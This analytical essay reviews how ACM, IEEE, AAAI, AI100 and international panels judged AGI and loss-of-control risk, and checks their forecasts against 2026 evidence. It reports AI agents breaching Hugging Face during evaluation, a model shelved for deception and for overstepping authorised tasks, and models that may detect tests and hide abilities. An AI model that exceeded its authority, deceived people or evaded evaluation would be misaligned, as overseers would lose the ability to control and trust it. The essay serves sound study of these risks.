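ACM kept its focus on rules for people who build and sell software. In autumn 2022 its American and European policy committees expanded the seven transparency principles of 2017 into nine principles for responsible algorithmic systems. In the new list, they asked developers to minimise harm, limit environmental damage and build only systems they have the competence and authority to build.

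In June 2023, weeks after the extinction statement, ACM's Technology Policy Council published eight principles for generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. Four carried over ideas from the 2022 list. The other four concerned limits on deployment, ownership of creative work, control over personal data, and "correctability", meaning that providers should keep public records of their systems' errors.

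The principle on limits is the strictest of the eight. It would allow a high-risk system to operate only with adequate safeguards, including a human in the loop, and a clear consensus among the relevant stakeholders that its benefits substantially outweigh its harms. A regulator who applied this literally could keep many products off the market. But none of the eight principles deals with AGI or with a system that tries to get around the human in the loop.

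IEEE turned parts of its ethics programme into technical standards. One of them, IEEE 7009, approved in 2024, covers the fail-safe design of autonomous systems and includes ways to measure and certify how safely a system fails. The committee behind the dropped superintelligence chapter had similarly asked for systems that "fail gracefully". Unlike that chapter, the standard went through IEEE's full approval process, so IEEE now has an official text on this one goal.

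The chapter's other requirement, that systems let their operators shut them down, is much harder to certify. A system might shut down every time in a thousand laboratory tests, but if it can recognise a test, those results are little evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

### AAAI asks the field

In March 2025 AAAI published the report of a new Presidential Panel, led by Rossi, on the future of AI research. Its 25 members included Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the 2008–09 panel; Brooks, Etzioni, Stone and Tambe, who had served on AI100's 2016 panel; and Russell, who had criticised the 2016 report in print. Mackworth, Dietterich, Gil and Wooldridge also took part.

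AGI was one of the report's seventeen topics. The chapter on ethics and safety warned that the risks had become more urgent and more interconnected, and that the technical and regulatory means to deal with them were lacking. In 2009 the chairs had passed on advice to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, but by 2025 reassurance was no longer the main message.

The panel also surveyed the field. It received 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics.

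| Subject | Answer |
|---|---|
| Whether scaling up current AI approaches will produce AGI | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| Whether to aim for an acceptable balance of risk and benefit or to pursue AGI directly | 77% chose the balance, 23% AGI |
| Whether to halt AGI research until people can fully control such systems | 70% were against |
| Whether AGI systems developed by private companies should be publicly owned | 82% were in favour |
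| Whether public perceptions of AI's abilities match reality | 79% said no |

The first result, which is the best known, concerns only whether making existing kinds of system larger would produce AGI. It gives no date, though people easily mistake it for a forecast that AGI is far away. The 76% would include respondents who expected a new method to produce AGI by 2030. It would also include those who gave scaling a one-in-five chance of success, which is a large chance for an outcome nobody is prepared for.

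The result on halting research is ambiguous in a different way. Some of the 70% may have thought AGI harmless or impossible. Others may have been worried but thought "fully control" was too strict a condition, or that researchers would have to build more capable systems to learn how to control them. The panel took the result to mean that the field wanted to move forward cautiously, and the preference for balancing risk and benefit supports this. But the 475 respondents were people interested enough to take part, so the percentages may not represent AAAI's membership as a whole.

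The 2025 report has only the authority of a commissioned panel, since AAAI's members did not vote on it. Still, its mix of authors makes it hard to dismiss as the work of one camp, which was a fair complaint about IEEE's committee in 2016.

### Panels with a mandate to look

Meanwhile, the governments that met at Bletchley, England, for an AI safety summit in November 2023 asked for a series of scientific reports on AI's dangers, which is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), 29 nations, the United Nations (UN), the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to the advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and together they had full discretion over the report's content.

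The experts use "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the abilities this would require but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and so might hide dangerous abilities from evaluators.

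The series records disagreement about how likely loss of control is and doesn't try to resolve it. The January 2025 edition described some experts who thought it implausible, some who thought it likely, and others who thought it a modest possibility that deserved attention because it would be so severe. AI100's first panel faced the same range of opinion and deliberately gave little weight to either extreme. The newer approach is less comforting, but it shows ministers that informed people disagree, and by how much.

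As their terms required, the experts made no policy recommendations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a separate document published in July, does propose research. It has a section on assessing the risk of loss of control, as well as sections on evaluating systems and on building secure places to evaluate them. In the American research plan of 2016, the whole request for long-term safety work took up one paragraph.

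The UN General Assembly established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 experts from all regions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) dates the panel's preliminary report, a broad assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, to 1 July 2026. The panel then chose loss of control for its first thematic brief, released on 21 September. It was responding to an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

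The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control much as the earlier debate did, as people having no dependable way to steer, restrain or halt a system that acts on its own. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, named three conditions that could together lead to it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said that all three had come together in a real system that summer.

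The panel drew two lessons from the breach. The more obvious one is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. The graver one, in the panel's view, is that agents may develop their own goals in today's training, and may knowingly break safety rules and hide it. Better security would be enough to address the first problem, but if the second is also real, engineers have to design safeguards against a system that may understand them and plan around them. The panel leaves open whether today's safeguards could work in that case.

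The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat uncertainty about it as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Several of the earlier bodies had treated the lack of proof of the danger as proof that there was none.

Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, said that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already managed high-risk systems with incident reports, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards, but that these practices may not be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor. AAAI's 2016 reply to the White House had also recommended ordinary safety engineering, on the grounds that an AI system out of control was like any other machine out of control. The UN panel still recommended such practices but did not accept that AI systems were like other machines in this respect.

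The breach also shows a gap in ACM's principle on limits. The principle covers the deployment and use of AI, but OpenAI was still evaluating the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Bengio had a role in both international projects and signed the extinction statement, which is a reason not to count the projects as independent confirmation of each other. The experts he led wrote that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, and they included the views of colleagues who find the whole scenario implausible. A campaigner would have been reluctant to publish either point, which counts against the objection a sceptic could raise, that the report reflects the worries of the chairman governments picked.

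### *AI Goes Mainstream*

AI100 published its third report on 10 November 2026. Twelve people wrote it, compared with seventeen for each of the first two. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) lists Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker among the members under Wooldridge. Walsh had also been on the 2021 panel. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream* (Winter, 2026) also names Lucie Flek of the University of Bonn, Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt, and Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

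Rahwan described how the panel worked in hpd's *„KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden“* (2026), a German interview conducted by the Max Planck Society. Some members met during a conference in Singapore, but they made the most progress at a writing workshop that Wooldridge organised in Oxford early in 2026. Many rounds of comments followed, including from the Standing Committee. Much of the text therefore probably predates the summer's breach at Hugging Face. The panel acknowledged this problem, writing, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it."

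#### Which risks are "emerging"?

The panel condensed its findings into twelve takeaways. In one sentence of the tenth, it says that risks "once seen as pure science fiction" are now emerging and that existing ethical concerns "require ever more attention". The panel does not identify the emerging risks there. None of the twelve takeaways mentions AGI, superintelligence, human extinction or loss of control by name.

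The other takeaways suggest some candidates. The seventh describes military AI as having gone from "a hypothetical point of speculation" to a transformative force in active conflicts, which is nearly the same point as the tenth. The eighth is about fake images, audio and video so convincing that recordings can no longer be trusted by default. The sixth, on cybersecurity, comes closest to long-term risk. It distinguishes the abuse of AI, where a person uses it to attack someone, from the possibility that "powerful AI systems might cause real-world harms", where the panel's wording implies that the system itself does the harm.

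On this evidence, the panel probably meant a mix of dangers, some involving AI that acts against its operators' wishes. Quoting the line as Stanford's admission that AI may wipe out humanity reads too much into it. It would also be odd to read the line as being only about weapons and deepfakes, because the best-known science fiction about AI is about machines that people cannot stop.

Still, the change from the earlier reports is considerable. The first panel said in its summary that AI was no imminent threat to humankind, and the second left its few sentences on losing control out of its summaries. The third panel put a warning about once-fictional risks in its main list. By calling these risks "emerging", it treated them as a present concern rather than one to leave to a later generation.

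The sentence also treats new risks and familiar ethical problems together. The 2026 panel asked for more attention to existing concerns while announcing new ones, whereas the earlier texts often presented the two as competing for attention.

The phrase "once seen as" does not identify who held that view. They must include AI100's own organisers, since Grosz and Stone wrote in 2018 that a general-purpose capability in AI "remains science fiction". In a statement that Constantin quotes, Wooldridge said that "powerful general purpose AI tools" had gone from "a point of speculation to an everyday reality" since 2021. He may not mean quite the same thing as Grosz and Stone, because a general-purpose tool can still be much less versatile than a person. But the first panel's best reason for thinking general AI was distant was that each system did one job, and Wooldridge, the third panel's chair,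 no longer describes AI that way.

#### What the third panel made of the first two

Smith reports that the third panel had the job of comparing developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments. Rahwan thought the 2021 report had been very positive about the potential for rapid progress but had failed to foresee the "ChatGPT moment", when AI became a mainstream subject and huge numbers of people began using it. His interviewer said the new report showed that even the previous panel's experts had often underestimated the pace of progress. According to the twelfth takeaway, "few people predicted where AI would be today, even five years ago".

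Rahwan attributed the difficulty of prediction to scaling, the practice of building AI systems with ever more data and computing power. Enlarging existing kinds of model gave them new abilities without the new scientific insights that researchers had thought more intelligent machines would require. If he is right, the earlier panels went wrong partly because they judged the distance to general AI by how many ideas still seemed to be missing.

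Rahwan's account is compatible with the AAAI survey of 2025, even though most respondents doubted that scaling would lead to AGI. Scaling may have achieved far more than researchers expected and still stop short of AGI. The 2026 panel believes that scaling is running into limits on data and computing power. It expects progress to come increasingly from reasoning and from "inference-time compute", the computing a model does while it works on an answer.

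That forecast could be wrong. The 2021 panel had also called the growth of language models unsupportable, but by Rahwan's account scaling then drove explosive progress. To its credit, the 2026 panel did not present the limits as reassuring, and wrote that if the current pace continues, the next five years should "surprise us just as much".

For long-term risk, the direction of the earlier errors matters more than their size, because a panel that underestimates the speed of progress will also overestimate the time left to prepare. In its twelve takeaways, the third panel criticizes only the errors about speed. It does not return to the 2016 finding about humankind, so AI100 has still not said in its headline conclusions whether it stands by that finding.

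#### Money and governance

According to Constantin, the panel found that investment in data centres and chips had surpassed earlier booms, and that the chip maker Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of the gains in the American stock market in 2025. It found no sign yet of AI's economic effect in national statistics or in companies' returns on their investment. "AI is not yet paying its way," it wrote. Critics of the extinction debate have often suspected that talk of dangerous AI is a way of advertising powerful AI. That explanation fits this panel less well, because it reported new risks while being unenthusiastic about the business case.

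On policy, the takeaways describe problems more than they recommend solutions. The public has had "little say" in how companies develop and deploy AI, and a small number of American and Chinese organisations control the most advanced systems. Governance is fragmented, governments increasingly frame it as a national security issue, and states agree little on its direction. A line about the new report, which appears beside Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), describes a technology that has "outrun both expectations and governance".

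In 2016 the worry was that badly informed governments would regulate too much, but ten years later the panel complains that governments cannot agree on what to do. The takeaways do not include a request for research on keeping control of capable systems, although the Singapore priorities had included the subject four months earlier and the UN panel had called for new safeguards in September.

### Who moved, and who has not answered

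| Text | Who stands behind it | On loss of control or extinction | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI leaders' letter, April 2023 | Nineteen people, in their own names | Not among the listed concerns | Research and collaboration |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Its signatories | Extinction risk is a global priority | None beyond that |
| ACM principles, June 2023 | ACM's policy council | No principle on it | Safeguards, with a human in the loop |
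| BCS letter, July 2023 | BCS and over 1,300 signatories | AI is not an existential threat | Professional standards and regulation |
| IEEE 7009, 2024 | IEEE, after full approval | Covers safe failure in general | Measure and certify it |
| AAAI panel, March 2025 | 25 authors | Chapters on AGI and on safety | Balance risk and benefit |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Over 100 experts | Beyond existing systems, and experts disagree about the future | None, by its terms |
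| UN panel's brief, September 2026 | 40 experts | Its conditions have come together once, with no forecast | Adapt old safeguards and develop new ones |
| AI100 takeaways, November 2026 | Twelve authors | Once-fictional risks are emerging | Little that is specific |

Of the older institutions, AI100 has changed its position the most. AAAI's panels have also shifted, from recommending reassurance in 2009 to treating AGI as a subject for open inquiry in 2025. ACM and IEEE have written more detailed rules for the systems engineers build now, but their positions on long-term risk have changed little.

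New evidence is part of the explanation, but the questions also changed. Governments asked the international experts to examine emerging risks, and the UN panel devoted a whole brief to losing control of AI. AI100's first panel had no such task. A society drafting general principles for its members doesn't have to address these risks unless someone puts them on the agenda.

The AAAI panel's report presents its authors' views, not AAAI's official position, and ACM's principles and IEEE's standard don't address whether AI could permanently escape human control. None of the three texts gives members an official answer to that question from their society. BCS gave its members an official answer in 2023 but didn't include the reasoning they would need to judge it.

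## Which of the 2016 and 2021 judgements have held up?

AI100's 2016 panel described the AI of its day accurately and was right that AI was not an imminent threat. Its claims about what AI could become have held up less well. The 2021 panel recognised several of the developments that would make AI more general, but greatly underestimated what they would achieve.

### Does each system still do one job?

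AI100's 2016 panel wrote that AI systems were specialised and that each application required "years of focused research". That was true in 2016, but ten years later one model can attempt many kinds of work without its makers having prepared it for each one.

The evaluation non-profit METR tested this directly by giving models coding problems, asking them to design new tests for AI, and having them score philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did far better at coding than at the other two tasks. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

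METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the figure at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It was about an hour in March 2025. Because the figure refers to human working time, a model may finish a 27-hour task much sooner, and it will fail at half of such tasks. Most of the tasks involve software.

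These estimates are rough. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. METR had few very long tasks and had partly guessed how long people would need for them. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, but METR's November figure, measured on different tasks, is close to her January guess. If a specialist can change her mind so much within two months, the 2016 panel deserves some leniency for a forecast that covered fifteen years.

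AI systems were specialised in 2016 but no longer are. Whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition. By the one used here, METR's results on judgement suggest that public models still fall short.

### Do machines have lasting goals of their own?

In 2016 the panel wrote that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. Much of the evidence that people might cite against this claim concerns long tasks that someone told a system to do, which are different from self-sustaining goals.

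According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and found a proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The agents kept to one aim throughout, but OpenAI had set it. A time horizon of 27 hours likewise measures how well a model carries out an assignment, and would be the same if the model had no aims of its own.

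To show that a system has a goal of its own, researchers would need to see it carry the goal from one assignment to the next, pursue it without being told to, or resist people's attempts to change it. Some evidence from 2026 points in this direction. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the UN's scientific panel warned that agents may develop their own goals in training. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company did so because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, and cites The Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

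Neither case establishes whether a system has lasting goals. A system may exceed its authority because that helps it finish its assigned task, as Russell's coffee robot would. It may also deceive people during one task and keep no aim afterwards. The panel was right about the years just after 2016, but whether any system has lasting goals in late 2026 is undecided.

Assigned goals can also be dangerous, as Russell argued. In 2016 hardly any machine could pursue a complicated goal for an hour without help, but systems can now do so for much longer.

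### Are superhuman machines "probably" impossible?

Mathematical results from 2026 are strong evidence against the panel's remark about superhuman robots if it referred to superintelligence. If the panel meant only the robots in films, nothing since 2016 has tested the remark.

In 1946 Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The Navier–Stokes result in September settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems with a computer-checked proof. On both problems, AI did what the best human specialists had tried and failed to do for decades.

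Credit for the second result is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects how much of the central idea can be credited to the machines, but it doesn't affect the Erdős result.

A sceptic can fairly reply that superhuman ability in mathematics is not superintelligence, because mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check whether a proof is right, so engineers can reward a model automatically each time it succeeds. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics for this reason, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. Nobody can check in seconds whether a political strategy or a new research direction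 is good.

AI has now surpassed the best human specialists in parts of one of the most demanding intellectual subjects. The panel's claim therefore looks wrong if read broadly, although it will remain formally undecided until someone builds a superintelligence or finds a barrier to building one.

The panel also expected people to keep an advantage in "complex reasoning and creative expression" as machines took over other tasks. It noted that theorem proving was receiving less attention from researchers.

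### Has progress been gradual?

The 2016 panel thought that gradual progress would make it easier for society to adapt. Progress has been fairly smooth. According to Kinniment and colleagues, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a time horizon of 27 hours would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, after a year.

The panel was right that progress would come without sudden jumps but wrong to find this reassuring, because growth at that rate can still leave people little time to adapt. If a regulator spent a year writing rules for systems that handle one-day tasks, systems would be handling tasks of two weeks or more by the time the rules were published.

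AI may also be speeding up its own development, as the intelligence explosion hypothesis requires. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

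Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. The doubling of speed shows that the feedback Good described in 1965 has probably begun, though a doubling is not an intelligence explosion. AAAI's 2008–09 panel and AI100's first panel gave little reason to expect that feedback.

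### What the 2021 panel expected

The table takes the 2021 panel's main expectations about general AI in turn.

| What AI100's 2021 panel wrote | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers that learn without human labels are a promising tool for more general AI | Models of this kind now attempt coding, mathematics and philosophy | Right |
| The dominance of deep learning may be ending, as models run into limits on size, data and computing power | Neural networks still lie behind the leading systems | Wrong so far |
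| Mathematical discovery remains an open challenge | AI has settled famous open problems, though people had posed them | True in 2021, largely overtaken |
| AI remains very far from human abilities in common sense, causal reasoning and analogy | Models excel where a computer can check the answer and do worse on judgement | Too pessimistic about reasoning, otherwise undecided |
| AI may never gain general intelligence without closer ties to the physical world | The largest gains came in software and mathematics, but public models still lack human judgement | Undecided |
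| An "AI Scientist" is an inspiring challenge for 2050 | AI finds important proofs but designs poor experiments in AI evaluation | Undecided, but ahead of schedule |

The 2021 panel described the open challenge in mathematics as producing an interesting new conjecture and then proving it in a way that people understand. The results on Erdős's problem and on fluid flow meet only part of that challenge, because AI was answering questions that people had asked. Choosing a good question resembles designing useful tests, the task at which METR's models did worst.

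Both panels made much the same mistake about deep learning in expecting a return to older methods. Their partial defence is that the programs that check AI's proofs use explicit logical rules, as the older methods did, and help make the results trustworthy. But those programs supplement neural networks and have not replaced them.

### Was the 2016 panel simply too cautious?

The first panel's other forecasts for 2030 have a mixed record and were not all too cautious, so general caution may not explain its doubts about superhuman machines.

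The 2016 panel was too optimistic about self-driving cars. It wrote that autonomous transportation would "soon be commonplace", cited a forecast that people would widely adopt self-driving cars by 2020, and expected traffic jams and parking problems to become obsolete. The 2021 panel called the 2020 date overly optimistic and expected the cars to spread slowly, more like flat-screen televisions than smartphones. The slower forecast has been more accurate. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets in November 2026. But California had just barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure, and Waymo had paused freeway rides nationwide.

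The 2016 panel was more careful about home robots, perhaps because one of its members, Rodney Brooks, had helped bring robotic vacuum cleaners to market. It observed that earlier hopes for new kinds of home robot had not been met, and it expected cost and unreliable hardware to limit such machines to narrow jobs. The 2021 panel found that the new applications had still not appeared. The 2016 panel also thought that research on robot arms might become useful in the home around 2025, which now looks early, though its full forecast runs until 2030.

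The 2016 report's view of radiology has held up well. It predicted that radiology would not be fully automated within fifteen years, but that software would help to sort images or provide a second check. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI assisted radiologists rather than replacing them. Radiologists who used AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it.

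The panel expected AI to replace tasks before it replaced whole jobs. This judgement has also held up, because AI100's third panel found no sign of AI's effects in national economic statistics, although those statistics may not show job losses in particular occupations.

The panel was too optimistic about driving, roughly right about medical images and jobs, and too pessimistic about reasoning. These forecasts are too few to establish a firm pattern, but they show that the panel didn't underestimate everything by a similar amount. It did best where progress depended on hardware, hospitals and employers, which its members could observe, and worst at judging how far one general method might go. Its view of superintelligence depended on that last judgement.

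### Has AI become an imminent threat?

The panel was right that AI was not an imminent threat to humankind in 2016, and no AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale it had in mind. People who said at the time that disaster was only a few years away were wrong, although Bostrom and Russell were not among them.

Ten years without an AI catastrophe are still weak evidence about the next ten. If the risk had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through the decade without one would have been about 90%. For most of the decade the risk was probably far lower, because AI systems were too limited to cause a catastrophe whatever their goals, so their record is not a test of systems that could.

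Companies and outside evaluators have begun to assess the risk directly. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published a much longer report in August 2026. That report covers three kinds of threat, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons.

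METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report that October. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

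This agreement with the 2016 panel is uncomfortable, because in both years the main reason for calling AI safe was that it could not yet do enough to be dangerous. That reason was strong in 2016, when systems were narrow and improving modestly, but it is much weaker when the length of tasks that models can complete grows tenfold a year, since it stops applying as the models improve.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra gives some support to both sides. A sceptic can point out that the company tested its model, found a fault and held the model back, as a responsible manufacturer in any industry would. But the fault was the kind that people worried about long-term risk had predicted, and this approach works only as long as tests reveal such faults. On the evidence available, "not imminent" is still the best guess for late 2026, but nobody can say it with the confidence the panel had in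 2016.

### The case for "normal technology"

The best recent defence of a view like the panel's is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

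Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects on the economy and society to take decades. An invention such as the language model has to become a product, then businesses and consumers have to decide to use it, and then whole industries have to reorganise around it. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit. They also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. In the future they describe, people and organisations remain in charge, and controlling AI becomes a growing part of many jobs.

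Narayanan and Kapoor improve considerably on the 2016 report. They explain why progress in the laboratory may not bring sudden change, discuss misalignment by name, and try to make testable predictions. They admit uncertainty and do not claim that progress will stop.

Several facts from 2026 support them. Waymo's cars have spread slowly, even though Waymo reports that they are in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. AI's economic effect does not yet show up in national statistics. The models METR tested did poorly on open-ended tasks, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that this did not surprise him.

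But slow adoption does little to prevent harm that occurs before adoption. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could do so without any customer adopting them. AI companies can also adopt their own inventions immediately. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI is already speeding up the earliest of the stages that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and that can continue even if hospitals and car makers change nothing.

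Readers may also conclude more from their forecast than it supports. They describe what they see as the median outcome and give no probabilities. If AI had a one-in-ten chance of escaping human control, the median outcome would still be that it stayed under control. Someone could therefore accept the whole forecast and still want strong precautions against an unlikely loss of control.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because the main dangers would then be familiar ones such as inequality. They prefer policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient whichever view is right. This is a serious argument against extreme restrictions, but it doesn't apply to research on control, which would be useful in either case and costs little by comparison.

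METR's reviews could eventually test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that control needs no technical breakthrough. If evaluators can one day attribute a low risk to safeguards that work on very capable models, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right on the most important point. In October 2026, METR could not yet attribute low risk to such safeguards.
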